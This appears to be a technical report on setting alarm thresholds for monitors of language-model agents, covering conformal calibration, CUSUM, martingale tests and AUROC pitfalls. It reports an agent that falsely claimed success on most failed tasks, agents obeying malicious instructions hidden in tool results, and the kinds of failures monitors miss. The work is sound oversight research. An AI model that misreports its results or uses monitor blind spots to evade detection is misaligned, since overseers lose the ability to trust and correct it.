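Both methods came close to their targets on average, but the fixed threshold detected far more failures early, except at the highest target. This is probably because this network's scores needed little correction for time, so the band mainly added estimation error. The calibration sets contained only 66 to 90 successful runs. Engineers can compare the two methods on separate tuning data, and the simpler one is the better starting point.

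Podolinsky and colleagues object that the run-maximum rule could give a false sense of safety because it met its 20% target in only 57% of the experiments. But a guarantee that holds on average should produce roughly that share. The standard deviation across experiments was 7.2 percentage points, which is also close to the 6 or so expected in theory with about 80 calibration runs and 80 test runs.

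Their preferred method, Learn then Test, met the target in every experiment where it certified a threshold. They set it to guarantee at least 35% early detection and at most 20% false alarms, both with 90% confidence. They could do this only because they also had 92 to 120 failed runs for calibration. The method certified a threshold in 7 of the 14 experiments, and in those the false alarm rate averaged 10.4% and early detection averaged 58.1%.

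### A fixed threshold against a sequential test

Schirmer and colleagues tested how well a fixed threshold works for language models. Their monitor scores an answer or conversation as it unfolds and raises an alarm the first time the score passes the threshold. They set the threshold in two ways. The first, conformal risk control, gives the same threshold here as the rank rule on run maxima. The second uses a Hoeffding-Bentkus upper confidence bound and gives a high-confidence guarantee.

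They compared both with the e-valuator, which Sadhuka and colleagues introduced in 2025. It estimates how many times more likely the whole history of scores so far would be for a bad sequence than for a good one. This requires examples of both kinds and a separate classifier for every step. One version raises an alarm when the ratio reaches 1/α, or 20 for a 5% limit, a cutoff from martingale theory. Another sets its cutoff using the highest ratio in each of a set of good sequences, so it also calibrates on run maxima, but with a different score.

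In the first tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral-7B attempted math problems, and a separate model scored each step of their solutions. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of the problems and Mistral-7B solved 26%. An alarm counted as false if the solution's final answer was correct. The other two tests involved harmful content. In one, the safety classifier Llama Guard scored each turn of conversations in which people had tried to provoke harmful replies. In the other, a small model trained for this purpose scored replies from the FineHarm dataset word by word.

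Both threshold methods kept false alarms within their guarantees in all the tests, but the e-valuator with the theoretical cutoff exceeded its 5% and 10% limits on Mistral's solutions. Its guarantee assumes that the likelihood ratio is exact, but the classifiers only estimate it. The version with the calibrated cutoff stayed within its limits because its calibration doesn't depend on how accurate the ratio is.

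No method was best at detection on every task. On the math problems, the upper confidence bound detected about as many wrong solutions as the e-valuator with the calibrated cutoff. Conformal risk control, which has a weaker guarantee, detected more than the upper confidence bound. The threshold methods did best on FineHarm, where they caught almost all harmful replies. The e-valuator did best on the conversations, but no method's detection rate was above 80%. Llama Guard had not been trained to judge unfinished conversations, and Schirmer and colleagues conclude that the quality of the score limits how well a monitor can perform.

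The quality of the score mattered more than the choice of method. Replacing the step-scoring model with Mistral's own token probabilities, which require no extra computation, reduced the detection rate at a 30% false alarm limit from over 90% to about 50%.

The fixed thresholds were also faster. On the math problems, they flagged wrong solutions about halfway through on average, while the e-valuators took much longer. This comparison somewhat favors the thresholds, because Schirmer and colleagues measured delay only for the sequences each monitor detected. A monitor that also catches errors visible only late in a sequence will have a longer average delay, even if it catches the others just as quickly. Still, an operator who wants a guarantee per run can reasonably start with a single fixed threshold, which needs no examples of bad sequences and no model of how scores develop.

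### CURA: adding up weak evidence

A fixed threshold on single scores misses a run in which every step is slightly odd but none stands out. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that accumulates evidence over the run. It watches a computer-use agent, which operates a desktop using screenshots, mouse and keyboard. The monitor is meant to catch task failure, so a benign run is one in which the agent fully solves the task.

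The agent, built on the language model qwen3.7-plus, attempted 361 tasks from the OSWorld benchmark. It solved 290 and failed 71. In 64 of the failed runs it finished by reporting success, and it never used the command for declaring failure. An operator relying on the agent's reports would have missed nearly all the failures.

CURA does not read the agent's internal activations or ask another language model for a judgment. After each step, it updates six signals:

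- how often the agent's written reasoning in the last ten steps contains phrases such as "not working" or "going in circles";
- how unusual the step's duration, output length, reasoning length and effect on the screen are for that type of action;
- how much the new screenshot differs from what a simple model, trained on successful runs, predicted;
- how many tokens the agent produced;
- how the agent's visits are distributed over the different screens it has seen;
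- how new the current screen is, where less novelty counts as more suspicious.

It puts the signals on a common scale and adds them up to get a step score *S*ₜ, which is around zero for a typical step. It then updates a running total:

*W*ₜ = max(0, *W*ₜ₋₁ + *S*ₜ − 0.5)

This is a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, a method E. S. Page published in 1954 for inspecting industrial production. The total starts at 0. Step scores of 0.2, 1.5, 2.0, −1.0 and 3.0 would give totals of 0, 1.0, 2.5, 1.0 and 3.5. Subtracting 0.5 at each step makes the total fall back during ordinary work. Because the total can't go below 0, low scores from a long uneventful start can't offset high scores later. CURA raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold.

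Kumar and colleagues use successful runs to set the threshold through Learn then Test, with exact binomial tests and 95% confidence. This is equivalent to applying the high-confidence rank rule to the highest total in each run.

| Limit on false alarms | Threshold | False alarms, calibration runs | Failures detected | Median warning before the end | False alarms, held-out runs | Failures detected, repeated splits |
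|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 42.70 | 2.4% | 28.2% | 42 steps | 1.9% | 24% |
| 10% | 16.97 | 6.6% | 42.3% | 31 steps | 5.6% | 41% |
| 20% | 5.47 | 15.9% | 60.6% | 19 steps | 14.0% | 56% |

At the 10% limit, CURA detected 30 of the 71 failures and raised false alarms on 19 of the 290 successful runs. But the threshold was chosen using those same 290 runs. The binomial test accepts a threshold only if at most 20 of them reach it, so almost any scoring method would have shown a false alarm rate just under 7%.

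The last two columns are better evidence. Kumar and colleagues randomly split the successful runs into three parts, one to fit the signals, one to set the threshold and one to test it, and repeated this 200 times. The false alarm rate on the test part exceeded the 10% limit in 4.5% of the splits, close to the 5% the guarantee allows. It exceeded the 5% limit in 2.0% of the splits and the 20% limit in 6.5%. Each test part is small, so some of these excesses are due to chance. All 200 splits also reuse the same 290 runs, so the results don't establish how the monitor would perform on other tasks.

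Failed runs tend to be longer than successful ones, with a median of 23 steps compared with 10, so much simpler monitors also work. Kumar and colleagues calibrated two such monitors by the same procedure. One uses only a cumulative sum of output tokens, and the other raises an alarm once a run reaches a certain number of steps. At the 10% limit, each detected 24 of the 71 failures, six fewer than CURA. With so few failures, that difference could easily be due to chance. CURA's lead was larger at the 20% limit, where it detected 43 failures, compared with 33 for the step counter and 27 for the token sum. At the 5% limit, CURA detected 20 and the token sum 19.

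### What the alarms were good for

In a simulation with a threshold tuned to give 10% false alarms, stopping every run when its alarm went off saved 28% of the agent's output tokens. It also reduced the share of solved tasks from 80.3% to 72.3%, because some of the stopped runs would have succeeded.

Kumar and colleagues got better results by calling in a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, which could correct the agent or make it plan again. They reran 70 of the failed tasks with the 20% threshold. The alarm went off in 38 of the reruns, and the agent solved 23 of the 70 tasks. It also solved 23 when Opus 5 planned every task from the start, so using the alarm gave the same result with help on about half as many tasks. The experiment does not isolate the value of the alarm, because some of the 23 might have succeeded on a second try without help, and the two approaches used Opus 5 in different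 ways.

False alarms also did harm here. Kumar and colleagues reran the 46 successful runs that had crossed the 20% threshold, with the same kind of help available, and the agent succeeded in only 38. Opus 5 had not intervened in two of the eight failures, so at least some of the failures were ordinary variation between attempts.

### The failures CURA misses

At the 10% limit, CURA missed 41 of the 71 failures. It did best on tasks that involve several applications, detecting 17 of 28 failures. It detected 3 of 10 in spreadsheets, 2 of 9 in the web browser, and none of the 5 in document editing and the media player. These numbers are small. In the failures CURA missed, the agent usually finished quickly, without repeating itself or doing anything else unusual, and wrongly reported success.

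A cumulative sum is badly suited to such runs. The step scores would have to average about 2.2 to reach the threshold of 16.97 within ten steps, but only just over 0.9 to reach it within 40. A lower threshold would catch more short failures but also raise more false alarms on long successful runs. Kumar and colleagues suggest a separate check when the agent reports that it has finished. If the company added one, it would have to calibrate the two alarms together or divide the false alarm limit between them, since either could interrupt a benign run.

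Some failures don't show in the agent's behavior. In one document-editing task, the agent carried out its plan without trouble, but the plan was based on wrong assumptions about the required style and would have scored 0.29 out of 1. When Kumar and colleagues gave the same agent the right content, it scored 0.99. None of CURA's signals distinguished the two runs, so no threshold would have helped.

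## Continuous monitoring without a fixed end

A company may run its agent with no planned end. Suppose the engineers set the threshold at the highest of their 99 benign scores, so that any one later benign run has at most a 1% chance of raising a false alarm. The monitor raises no false alarm in the next *m* benign runs only if the highest of all 99 + *m* scores is one of the original 99. If no scores tie, the probability of this is 99/(99 + *m*), which is 50% for 99 more runs, 9% for 1,000 and 1% for 9,801. The probability approaches zero as *m* grows, so a monitor that runs forever is certain to raise a false alarm eventually.

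This matters little if an alarm only sends one run to a reviewer, because the company can plan for one false alarm per hundred runs. It matters more if the engineers use the scores to judge whether the agent as a whole has changed, and an alarm takes it offline. They might run a significance test on each day's scores. Farran (2026) points out in *When Your Model Stops Working* that any test designed for a fixed sample will eventually raise a false alarm if it is repeated forever. *Who Drifted* (2026) studied pipelines where one language model grades another's output. A rolling z-test, which the study calls the industry default, raised false alarms on 75% of drift-free streams with one dataset and 67% with another.

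### What a guarantee can limit

An operator can limit the probability that the monitor ever raises a false alarm, for example to 5%, or require a minimum average wait before the first false alarm, for example 10,000 agent runs. Statisticians call this average wait the average run length.

Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, explain why a monitor can't have both a finite average wait before a false alarm and a 5% limit on the chance of ever raising one. Under that limit, at least 95% of benign streams never produce an alarm, so the average wait is infinite. If the average wait is finite, every benign stream will eventually produce a false alarm, with probability 1.

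A monitor with a long average wait before its first false alarm can also have a high chance of raising one early. For example, a monitor that raises a false alarm on the first run half the time, and otherwise after 20,000 runs, has an average wait of about 10,000 runs.

### Betting against the p-values

The conformal test martingale limits the probability of any false alarm. A martingale is a random process whose expected next value always equals its current value, like the wealth of someone who plays only fair games. Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021), in *Retrain or not retrain*, use it to decide when a prediction model needs retraining. For the company, the monitor would start with an imaginary wealth of 1 and do the following for each new run:

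1. Score the run and compute its randomized p-value, using all earlier runs as the calibration set.
2. Find the payout for that p-value. Any payout rule works if it never pays less than 0, its average over all values from 0 to 1 is 1, and the engineers choose it before they see the p-value.
3. Multiply the wealth by the payout.
4. Raise an alarm if the wealth is at least 1/α, which is 20 for a 5% limit. Otherwise, add the run to the calibration set and continue.

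If the runs are exchangeable, the p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, as Vovk (2019) explains in *Testing randomness*. They are independent because the newest run's rank does not depend on the order of the earlier ones. This independence requires a growing calibration set. If the engineers compared every run with the same 99, an unlucky set could make all later p-values too low, and the bets would no longer be fair.

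One possible payout is 1/(2√*p*). It pays more than 1 if *p* is below 0.25 and less than 1 if *p* is above it. Six runs might go like this:

| Run | *p* | Payout | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.625 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 2.5 | 1.56 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 1.25 | 1.95 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 5 | 9.77 |
| 6 | 0.04 | 2.5 | 24.41 |

The monitor raises an alarm at the sixth run. It would have needed a p-value of about 0.0006 to go from a wealth of 1 to 20 in a single run.

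The alarm is evidence that the stream has changed, not that the sixth run was bad. A false alarm now means an alarm while the stream is still exchangeable. If the agent had misbehaved in 2% of runs from the beginning, the monitor would have no change to detect. The company can avoid this by starting the stream with its 99 benign runs, so that misbehavior on the agent's first day counts as a change.

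### Ville's inequality

Jean Ville proved in 1939 that if a bettor starts with wealth of 1, makes only fair bets and never goes into debt, the probability that the wealth ever reaches *c* is at most 1/*c*. A monitor that raises an alarm when this wealth reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% probability of ever raising a false alarm. The guarantee is anytime-valid, meaning it holds however often engineers check the monitor and whenever they stop.

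To see why, suppose the monitor stops betting as soon as its wealth reaches *c*. Each bet is fair, and the decision to stop depends only on past results, so the expected wealth after *N* runs is still 1. Let *q* be the probability that the wealth has reached *c* by then. These cases contribute at least *c* × *q* to the expected wealth, and the other cases contribute at least 0. So *c* × *q* is at most 1, and *q* is at most 1/*c*. This bound holds for every *N*, so it also holds for an endless stream.

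The true probability of reaching the threshold is often lower than Ville's bound. In *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values*, De la Peña, Klass and colleagues (2026) attribute the difference to overshoot, wealth that remains in streams that never reach the threshold, and bets that lose money on average. Overshoot occurred in the example when the wealth jumped to 24.41 instead of stopping at 20. In one of their examples, the wealth goes from 1 to 4 with probability 10%, stays at 1 with probability 30% and otherwise falls to 0. It has a 10% chance of reaching 3, while Ville's inequality allows up to 33%. De la Peña and colleagues also show that engineers who commit to a fixed number of runs can sometimes use a lower threshold and detect more.

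The same kind of betting also works within a single agent run. Kumar and colleagues built a version of CURA this way, and its false alarm rate was 9.7% with the limit set at 10%.

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested a related method on four classifiers that screen text for language models. The method raised false alarms on 0% to 1% of 200 simulated streams per classifier, while a detector that compares the distribution of recent scores with a reference sample did so on 2% to 9.5%. But because Leong's method uses a fixed set of 500 reference scores, its measured rates are not backed by a proven anytime bound.

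### How long detection takes

The choice of score affects how quickly the monitor detects a change. Vovk and colleagues trained several models to predict the quality of white wines, then tested them on a stream of 1,000 more white wines followed by red ones. With a threshold of 100, for a 1% limit, the median delay ranged from 29 to 720 red wines, depending on the score. In some tests, the wealth eventually stopped growing because the red wines had joined the comparison set and begun to look normal. A monitor can therefore miss a change entirely if it doesn't detect it early.

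Late changes are harder to detect. On an exchangeable stream, the payout rule 1/(2√*p*) typically shrinks the wealth by about 18% per run. The expected wealth stays at 1 only because the wealth grows enormously on a few extremely rare streams. After 1,000 uneventful runs, the wealth is typically around 10⁻⁸⁴. If every run after that had a p-value of 0.01, the wealth would take 122 runs to reach 20, compared with two at the start of the stream.

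Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that the standard method's detection delay can grow in proportion to the time before the change. Their remedy divides the initial wealth among many imaginary gamblers. One starts betting at each run, and those who haven't started keep their shares. The total wealth still comes from fair bets, so Ville's inequality still limits the chance of a false alarm, and a gambler who starts just after the change hasn't lost anything. With suitable scores and bets, the delay grows only with the logarithm of the time before the change. In one simulation with a 5% limit, this version detected the change up to about 350 times faster.

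### Resets and e-detectors

After an alarm, the engineers may reset the wealth to 1 and continue monitoring. Ville's inequality also applies to the bets after the reset, so the probability of a second false alarm is at most 5% of 5%, or 0.25%.

If the company resets the wealth every Monday to make up for past losses, each week has a new false alarm probability of up to 5%. Over a year, the probability of at least one false alarm can reach 93%.

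An operator who can tolerate occasional false alarms can reset much more often and limit the average wait instead. The CUSUM procedure resets the wealth to 1 whenever it has fallen below 1:

new value = payout × max(previous value, 1)

This is the multiplicative counterpart of the running total in CURA. The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure instead adds one unit of money before each bet:

new value = payout × (previous value + 1)

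CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts both start at 0 and raise an alarm when their value reaches a threshold *c*. For the six runs in the table, CUSUM ends at 39 and Shiryaev–Roberts at 133. A threshold of 10,000 gives either one an average wait of at least 10,000 runs before a false alarm.

Vovk proves this for Shiryaev–Roberts by calculating the expected total of the money at the first alarm. The monitor adds one unit per run and fair bets don't change the expected total, so it equals the expected number of runs so far. Since the total is at least *c* at the alarm, the average wait is at least *c* runs. The CUSUM value is never higher than the Shiryaev–Roberts value, so its average wait is at least as long. Vovk also shows that if the procedure restarts after each alarm, the long-run frequency of false alarms is at most 1/*c*.

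*E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) generalizes the idea. An e-detector is a nonnegative process whose expected value at any stopping time is at most the expected number of steps so far. By the same argument, a threshold of 1/α makes the average wait for a false alarm at least 1/α steps. The paper applies an e-detector with a threshold of 1,000 to the Cleveland Cavaliers' basketball results and detects an improvement in the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had returned to the team. The detector tested whether the team was still losing by at least one point on average, without assuming that games were exchangeable.

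A false alarm can come much sooner than the average wait. Vovk and colleagues simulated the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure 100,000 times with a threshold of one million. The average wait was 1.125 million observations, but a quarter of the alarms came within 320,000. For their own e-detectors, Bhattacharyya and Ramdas guarantee that if the average wait is at least γ, the probability of a false alarm in the first *m* runs is at most *m*/γ. With γ at 10,000, the probability of a false alarm in the first 500 runs is at most 5%.

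### When scores depend on each other

Everything here that relies on conformal p-values requires exchangeability. Two 2026 studies measured what happens without it, but they monitored forecasting models, not language model agents.

*When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (Han and Qu, 2026) tested a monitor on three general-purpose forecasting models and five streams of real data, including weather, traffic and electricity. At every step, the model predicted the next 96 values, and a small adapter learned from the errors to correct later forecasts. The monitor scored the size of each error relative to what the adapter expected, then updated its wealth using a mixture of 19 payout rules. When the wealth reached 20, the monitor raised an alarm and reset the wealth. In the full version, the alarm also changed the adapter's settings to make it adapt faster.

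Because the monitor departed from the standard method by comparing each score only with the previous 250, Han and Qu tested the same code on synthetic exchangeable scores. It raised an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs under each condition. On the real streams, it raised alarms in all 135 runs, between 18 and 1,340 times per run. If those scores had been exchangeable, Ville's inequality would have limited the expected number of runs with an alarm to about 7.

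Real weather and traffic do change, so not all of these alarms were false in the everyday sense. But the monitor also raised alarms in all 60 runs when Han and Qu fed the whole system synthetic data with no drift. In *The Premise Is the Problem*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) traced these alarms to the adapter, which was still estimating how noisy the data were. The scores rose steadily as its estimate improved. When they held the estimate fixed, the monitor raised alarms in only 1 to 3 of 60 runs. On the real streams, it still raised alarms in all 45 runs with the estimate held fixed.

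Another cause is overlap between forecasts. Each forecast covers 96 values and shares 95 of them with the next, so one surprising value affects 96 scores in a row. Han and colleagues prove that such scores are not exchangeable even if the forecaster is perfect and the noise is independent. They isolated the effect by simulating 60 runs of 20,000 steps with the standard martingale. The wealth reached 20 in 2 or 3 runs when each forecast had fresh noise, and in 58 or 59 when consecutive forecasts shared values, depending on the random numbers used to break ties.

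Using only every 96th score removes the overlap and restores the guarantee in the simulation with a perfect forecaster. On the real streams, it cut the share of score sequences that reached the threshold from about 65% to about 4%, though part of that drop may come from having far fewer scores. Removing the adapter didn't solve the problem either, because the errors of the uncorrected forecasting models raised alarms in all 45 runs.

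Han and Qu tried relaxing the guarantee by replaying the p-values through CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts e-detectors, but both detectors raised alarms in all 135 runs at every threshold tried, up to 100,000. With a threshold of 10,000, Shiryaev–Roberts raised a median of 320 alarms per run, compared with the 1.3 to 5.2 expected if the scores were exchangeable.

The alarms also made the forecasts worse. During a disturbance in the weather data, the monitor raised an alarm every 5 to 10 steps, which kept the adapter's emergency settings switched on. With one forecasting model, the peak error was 12 times as large as without the monitor. With the other two, the forecasts became so inaccurate that all six runs ended early. Han and Qu attribute this failure mainly to one part of the adapter's response to alarms, which greatly increased the adapter's uncertainty about what it had learned.

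### What agent logs may have in common with forecasts

Neither study shows how often monitors of language model agents would have these problems, but agent logs can have the same features. Suppose a monitor scores the last 20 messages each time a new one arrives. Consecutive scores then share 19 messages, and one odd message can raise 20 scores in a row. If the monitor scores the whole transcript so far, consecutive scores overlap even more.

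Taking the highest score from each run, as in the previous section, removes the overlap within runs, but runs can still be related, for example if an employee sends a series of similar requests. Vovk and colleagues suggest adding new observations in randomly shuffled batches. If the company shuffled each day's runs before testing them, a difference between mornings and afternoons would no longer cause alarms, but a difference between Mondays and Sundays still could. Shuffling would also delay any alarm until the end of the day.

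Feedback is harder to remove. If an alarm blocks a command, the agent may try an unusual workaround that also scores high. If engineers change the agent's instructions after an alarm, later runs will differ from earlier ones because of the monitor. The company could apply the martingale to a random sample of runs in which alarms have no effect, but the monitor would not protect those runs.

A monitor can also miss a change when the system it monitors adapts to it. When Han and colleagues introduced a lasting change into the data, an e-detector applied to the uncorrected models' errors detected it within 960 steps in 28 of 45 runs, while one applied to the adapter's errors detected it in none. The scores were dependent, so neither result comes with a guarantee, but the first detector raised no alarms on the unchanged data. An agent with a memory might similarly adapt to new conditions, and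 its scores would then return to normal.

Some tests look for a rise in a monitor's error rate and ignore harmless changes. In *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*, Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026) instead bet against the claim that an autonomous agent's surroundings still match a formal model. Under the model in one example, a simulated agent moves in the intended direction with a probability between 65% and 85%. A bet that pays 1.1 for such a move and 0.4 for a slip has an expected payout of at most 0.995, so Ville's inequality applies even if the probability varies within that range from step to step. This approach needs a model of what the agent may encounter, which few companies could write down for a coding agent.

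### Testing the deployed code

Han and Qu recommend that anyone who claims an anytime-valid guarantee run the deployed code on data known to be exchangeable, for as many steps as it will run in practice. Developers should report how many of these runs raise an alarm, the raw number of alarms on clean real data, and the results of checks for dependence.

The company could do this with an archive of scores from benign runs. The engineers would shuffle the archive many times to make its order exchangeable, run the monitor on each shuffled version, and count how many versions raise an alarm. If the false alarm limit is 5% and far more than 5% of the versions raise an alarm, the code has a fault or departs from the standard method in a way that matters. A small test can miss such a problem, since even zero alarms in 60 shuffles is compatible with a true rate of almost 5%.

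Then they would run the archive in its original order. Vovk did this with 9,298 images of handwritten digits. The wealth rose to about 5 × 10¹⁸ in the original order and ended at 0.014 after shuffling. A similar gap in the company's archive would mean that the order of its benign runs isn't random, and that the 5% limit doesn't apply to its live stream.

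## What a monitor still detects at a guaranteed false alarm rate

An operator who has bounded the false alarm rate still needs to know how much misbehavior the monitor catches. The operator can't estimate this from the company's 99 benign runs, because they contain no information about how misbehaving runs score.

To bound the share of misbehavior that the monitor misses, the engineers need examples of misbehavior, and the same arithmetic determines how many. Limiting misses to 5% with 95% confidence requires at least 59 examples, so Anthropic's 52 real oversteps would have been too few even if the monitor had caught every one. The examples must also resemble the misbehavior that the monitor will encounter later, which is harder to ensure than it is for benign runs.

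### Why a good ranking can hide poor detection

Researchers often summarize a monitor's quality in one number, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The curve plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate at every threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen misbehaving run scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, with ties counting half. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect monitor gives 1.

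The AUROC is also the average detection rate as the false alarm rate goes from 0% to 100%. False alarm rates up to 5% have only a twentieth of the weight in that average, and rates up to 1% only a hundredth, yet operators can rarely tolerate higher rates. In the earlier example, database migrations score 0.97. If they make up 6% of benign runs, and every misbehaving run scores 0.90, higher than the other 94% of benign runs, the AUROC is 0.94. But with a 5% limit on false alarms, the monitor detects no misbehaving runs, because a threshold below 0.97 would flag all the migrations and exceed the limit.

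A monitor with AUROC *A* detects at least 1 − (1 − *A*)/α of misbehavior at a false alarm rate of α. With an AUROC of 0.957, this minimum is only 14% at a 5% false alarm rate. At a 1% false alarm rate, an AUROC of 0.99 or less does not guarantee that the monitor detects any misbehavior.

The AUROC can still be good enough for comparing methods. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026), an audit of detectors for rule violations, repeated its main comparisons with four measures and reached the same conclusions each time. One detector, ICS, beat a word-based baseline in 18 of 20 domains by AUROC and in 17 by detection rate at a 10% false alarm rate. But an operator also needs to know how many alarms to expect. When set to catch 95% of violations, ICS raised false alarms on 16.4% of the other cases, and the baseline on 42.6%.

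### Gao's audit of activation monitors

Gao tested how far a high AUROC carries over to detection under a certified limit on false alarms. The audit covers four settings, and only the third involves misbehavior by an agent:

- Models Under Pressure, where the monitor picks out high-stakes messages from users;
- LASR, where it predicts whether the language model Llama-3.2-3B will refuse a request;
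- AgentDojo, where it predicts whether an agent will carry out malicious instructions hidden in a tool result;
- ST-WebAgentBench, where it predicts whether a web-browsing agent will fail its task.

In each setting, Gao compared a monitor that reads the visible text, a probe that reads the model's activations, and a joint monitor that combines the two. Gao set the thresholds with the high-confidence rank rule at 95% confidence. The table shows the joint monitors' results at a 5% limit on the false alarm rate.

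| Setting | Benign calibration cases | AUROC | False alarm rate in the test | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | 69 | 0.957 | 0.7% | 64% |
| LASR | 372 | 0.935 | 2.4% | 72% |
| AgentDojo | 100 | 0.799 | 0% | 3% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | 23 | 0.871 | No threshold | No threshold |

Before this analysis, Gao had set a goal of at least 80% detection at false alarm limits of both 5% and 10%. No monitor reached it. At the 10% limit, the joint monitor detected 74% in Models Under Pressure and 78% in LASR.

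Detection fell short in the first two settings for different reasons. In Models Under Pressure, the rule had to set the threshold at the highest of only 69 benign scores, which gives an average false alarm rate of 1.4%, far below the 5% that Gao would have accepted. More calibration data would allow a lower threshold and probably more detection. In LASR, the main problem was that too many of the requests the model refused scored no higher than the most suspicious-looking of the others. Calibration had a smaller effect there, since removing the extra margin for 95% confidence raised the activation probe's detection rate at the 5% level only from 72% to 75%.

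Monitors with similar AUROCs sometimes had very different detection rates. In Models Under Pressure, the text monitor had an AUROC of 0.940, only 0.017 below the joint monitor, but it detected 38% of high-stakes messages at the 5% limit, compared with 64% for the joint monitor. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in detection rates runs from 15 to 43 percentage points.

AUROC and detection at a fixed false alarm limit can move in opposite directions. Gao retrained the LASR probe to concentrate on false alarm rates below 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but its detection rate at the 10% limit rose from 78% to 81%, with fewer false alarms. A developer choosing by AUROC would have rejected the monitor that did better at that limit. Gao treats this result as exploratory because the test results were already known. A similar attempt at the 5% limit reduced detection from 72%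 to 57%.

The starkest result was on AgentDojo, where a probe that averaged the activations over the whole request had an AUROC of 0.922. At the 5% false alarm limit, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the malicious instructions at least once in ten attempts. At the 10% limit, it detected four. With 38 cases, the true detection rate at the 5% limit could still be as high as 9%.

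Part of the contrast arises because the 0.922 measures how well the probe ranks single attempts, while the detection rate counts whole cases of up to ten attempts. For the audit's main monitors, the AUROC over whole cases was about 0.8. When Gao recalculated the results with one attempt per case, the text monitor detected 5 of 14 cases at the 5% limit, compared with 2 of 38 with ten attempts.

At the 5% limit, the few AgentDojo detections all came from tasks in a simulated Slack workspace, as did both of the text monitor's false alarms. That monitor's false alarm rate was 14% on Slack tasks, compared with 2.7% overall.

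Gao could not certify any threshold in ST-WebAgentBench with only 23 benign cases. The probe's AUROC of 0.874 may reflect real predictive ability, but using the probe with this guarantee would require more benign cases.

### How much weight the audit can bear

Adding activations clearly improved detection at the 5% limit in Models Under Pressure and LASR, so Gao does not conclude that activation monitors fail in general. The four settings are also not a random sample of tasks, so the audit can't show how often a monitor with a high AUROC will perform poorly at that limit.

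The first two settings are retrospective because Gao had seen earlier results on the same benchmarks. LASR's published test set also shares 207 of its 969 requests with the training set, though the joint monitor still detected 71% of refusals among the other 762. Gao fixed the analysis of the other two settings in advance, but both test sets were slightly smaller than the audit required. AgentDojo had 38 positive cases instead of 40, and ST-WebAgentBench had 28 benign test cases instead of 29. Both settings used a single layer of one 7-billion-parameter model. The AgentDojo test included only one kind of attack, and the ST-WebAgentBench test included only one web application. Gao did not test attackers who adapt to the monitor or measine the cost of human review.

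Even so, a few examples are enough to show that a high AUROC doesn't imply good detection at a low false alarm rate. Detection varied just as widely in the earlier tests of whole-run monitors. CURA detected 28% of failures at a 5% limit, while the monitor in one of Schirmer and colleagues' tests detected almost all harmful replies.

### When misbehavior is rare

Most of a monitor's alarms can be false even if it has a low false alarm rate and detects most harmful sessions. Suppose a provider runs one million agent sessions a day, of which 1 in 100,000 is harmful, and its monitor has a false alarm rate of 0.1% and detects 80% of harmful sessions. Each day, the monitor catches 8 of the 10 harmful sessions and raises about 1,000 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are true.

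If a fraction π of sessions is harmful and the monitor's detection rate is *d*, Bayes' theorem gives the share of alarms that are true as

π*d* / (π*d* + (1 − π)α)

When π is tiny, the false alarm rate α matters far more than the detection rate. In this example, perfect detection would add only two true alarms a day, while cutting the false alarm rate to a tenth would remove 900 false ones. The table's assumption that detection stays at 80% is optimistic, because a lower false alarm rate requires a higher threshold, which tends to reduce detection.

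| False alarm rate | False alarms a day | True alarms a day | Share of alarms that are true | Benign examples needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 8 | 0.08% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 8 | 0.8% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 8 | 7% | 29,956 |
| 0.001% | 10 | 8 | 44% | 299,572 |

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined software that detects break-ins on a small computer network. The network logs a million records a day, 20 of them left by intruders. Even if the software caught all 20, only about 2% of its alarms would be true at a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000. At 1 in 100,000, about two thirds would be true. Axelsson doubted that any detector could reach a rate of 1 in 100,000 while still catching at least half of the intrusions. He also expected a security officer who sees mostly false alarms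 to start ignoring all alarms. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, writes that people in the field still lack a clear idea of how low a false alarm rate has to be.

Very low false alarm rates are possible in practice. OpenAI's monitor of internal coding agents raised about 1,000 moderate alerts in tens of millions of runs, so even if every alert was false, its false alarm rate at that severity was at most about 1 in 10,000. Its miss rate is harder to estimate. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI says the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how often the monitor missed problems that employees also failed to notice.

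A second monitor can make a very low false alarm rate practical. Suppose the provider sends the 1,000 or so daily alarms to a slower, more careful monitor. Engineers read a random sample of these sessions until they have 99 benign ones, and set the second monitor's threshold at the fifth highest score it gives them. On average, at most 5% of the first monitor's false alarms then remain, or about 50 a day. The combined false alarm rate is at most 0.005%, which a single monitor would need 19,999 benign examples to guarantee. The second monitor will also dismiss some of the 8 true alarms, and engineers again can't tell how many from the benign examples.

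### Limiting the share of false alarms

The provider may care less about the false alarm rate than about how much of its reviewers' time goes to waste. Statisticians call the expected share of alarms that are false the false discovery rate, and count the share as zero if there are no alarms. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, published in 1995, keeps this rate below a chosen target without any estimate of how common misbehavior is. It works on a batch of *m* runs:

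1. Compute a conformal p-value for each run and sort the p-values from lowest to highest.
2. Compare the *k*-th lowest with α*k*/*m*, where α is now the target for the false discovery rate.
3. Find the largest *k* for which the p-value is at or below this limit, and flag the *k* runs with the lowest p-values.

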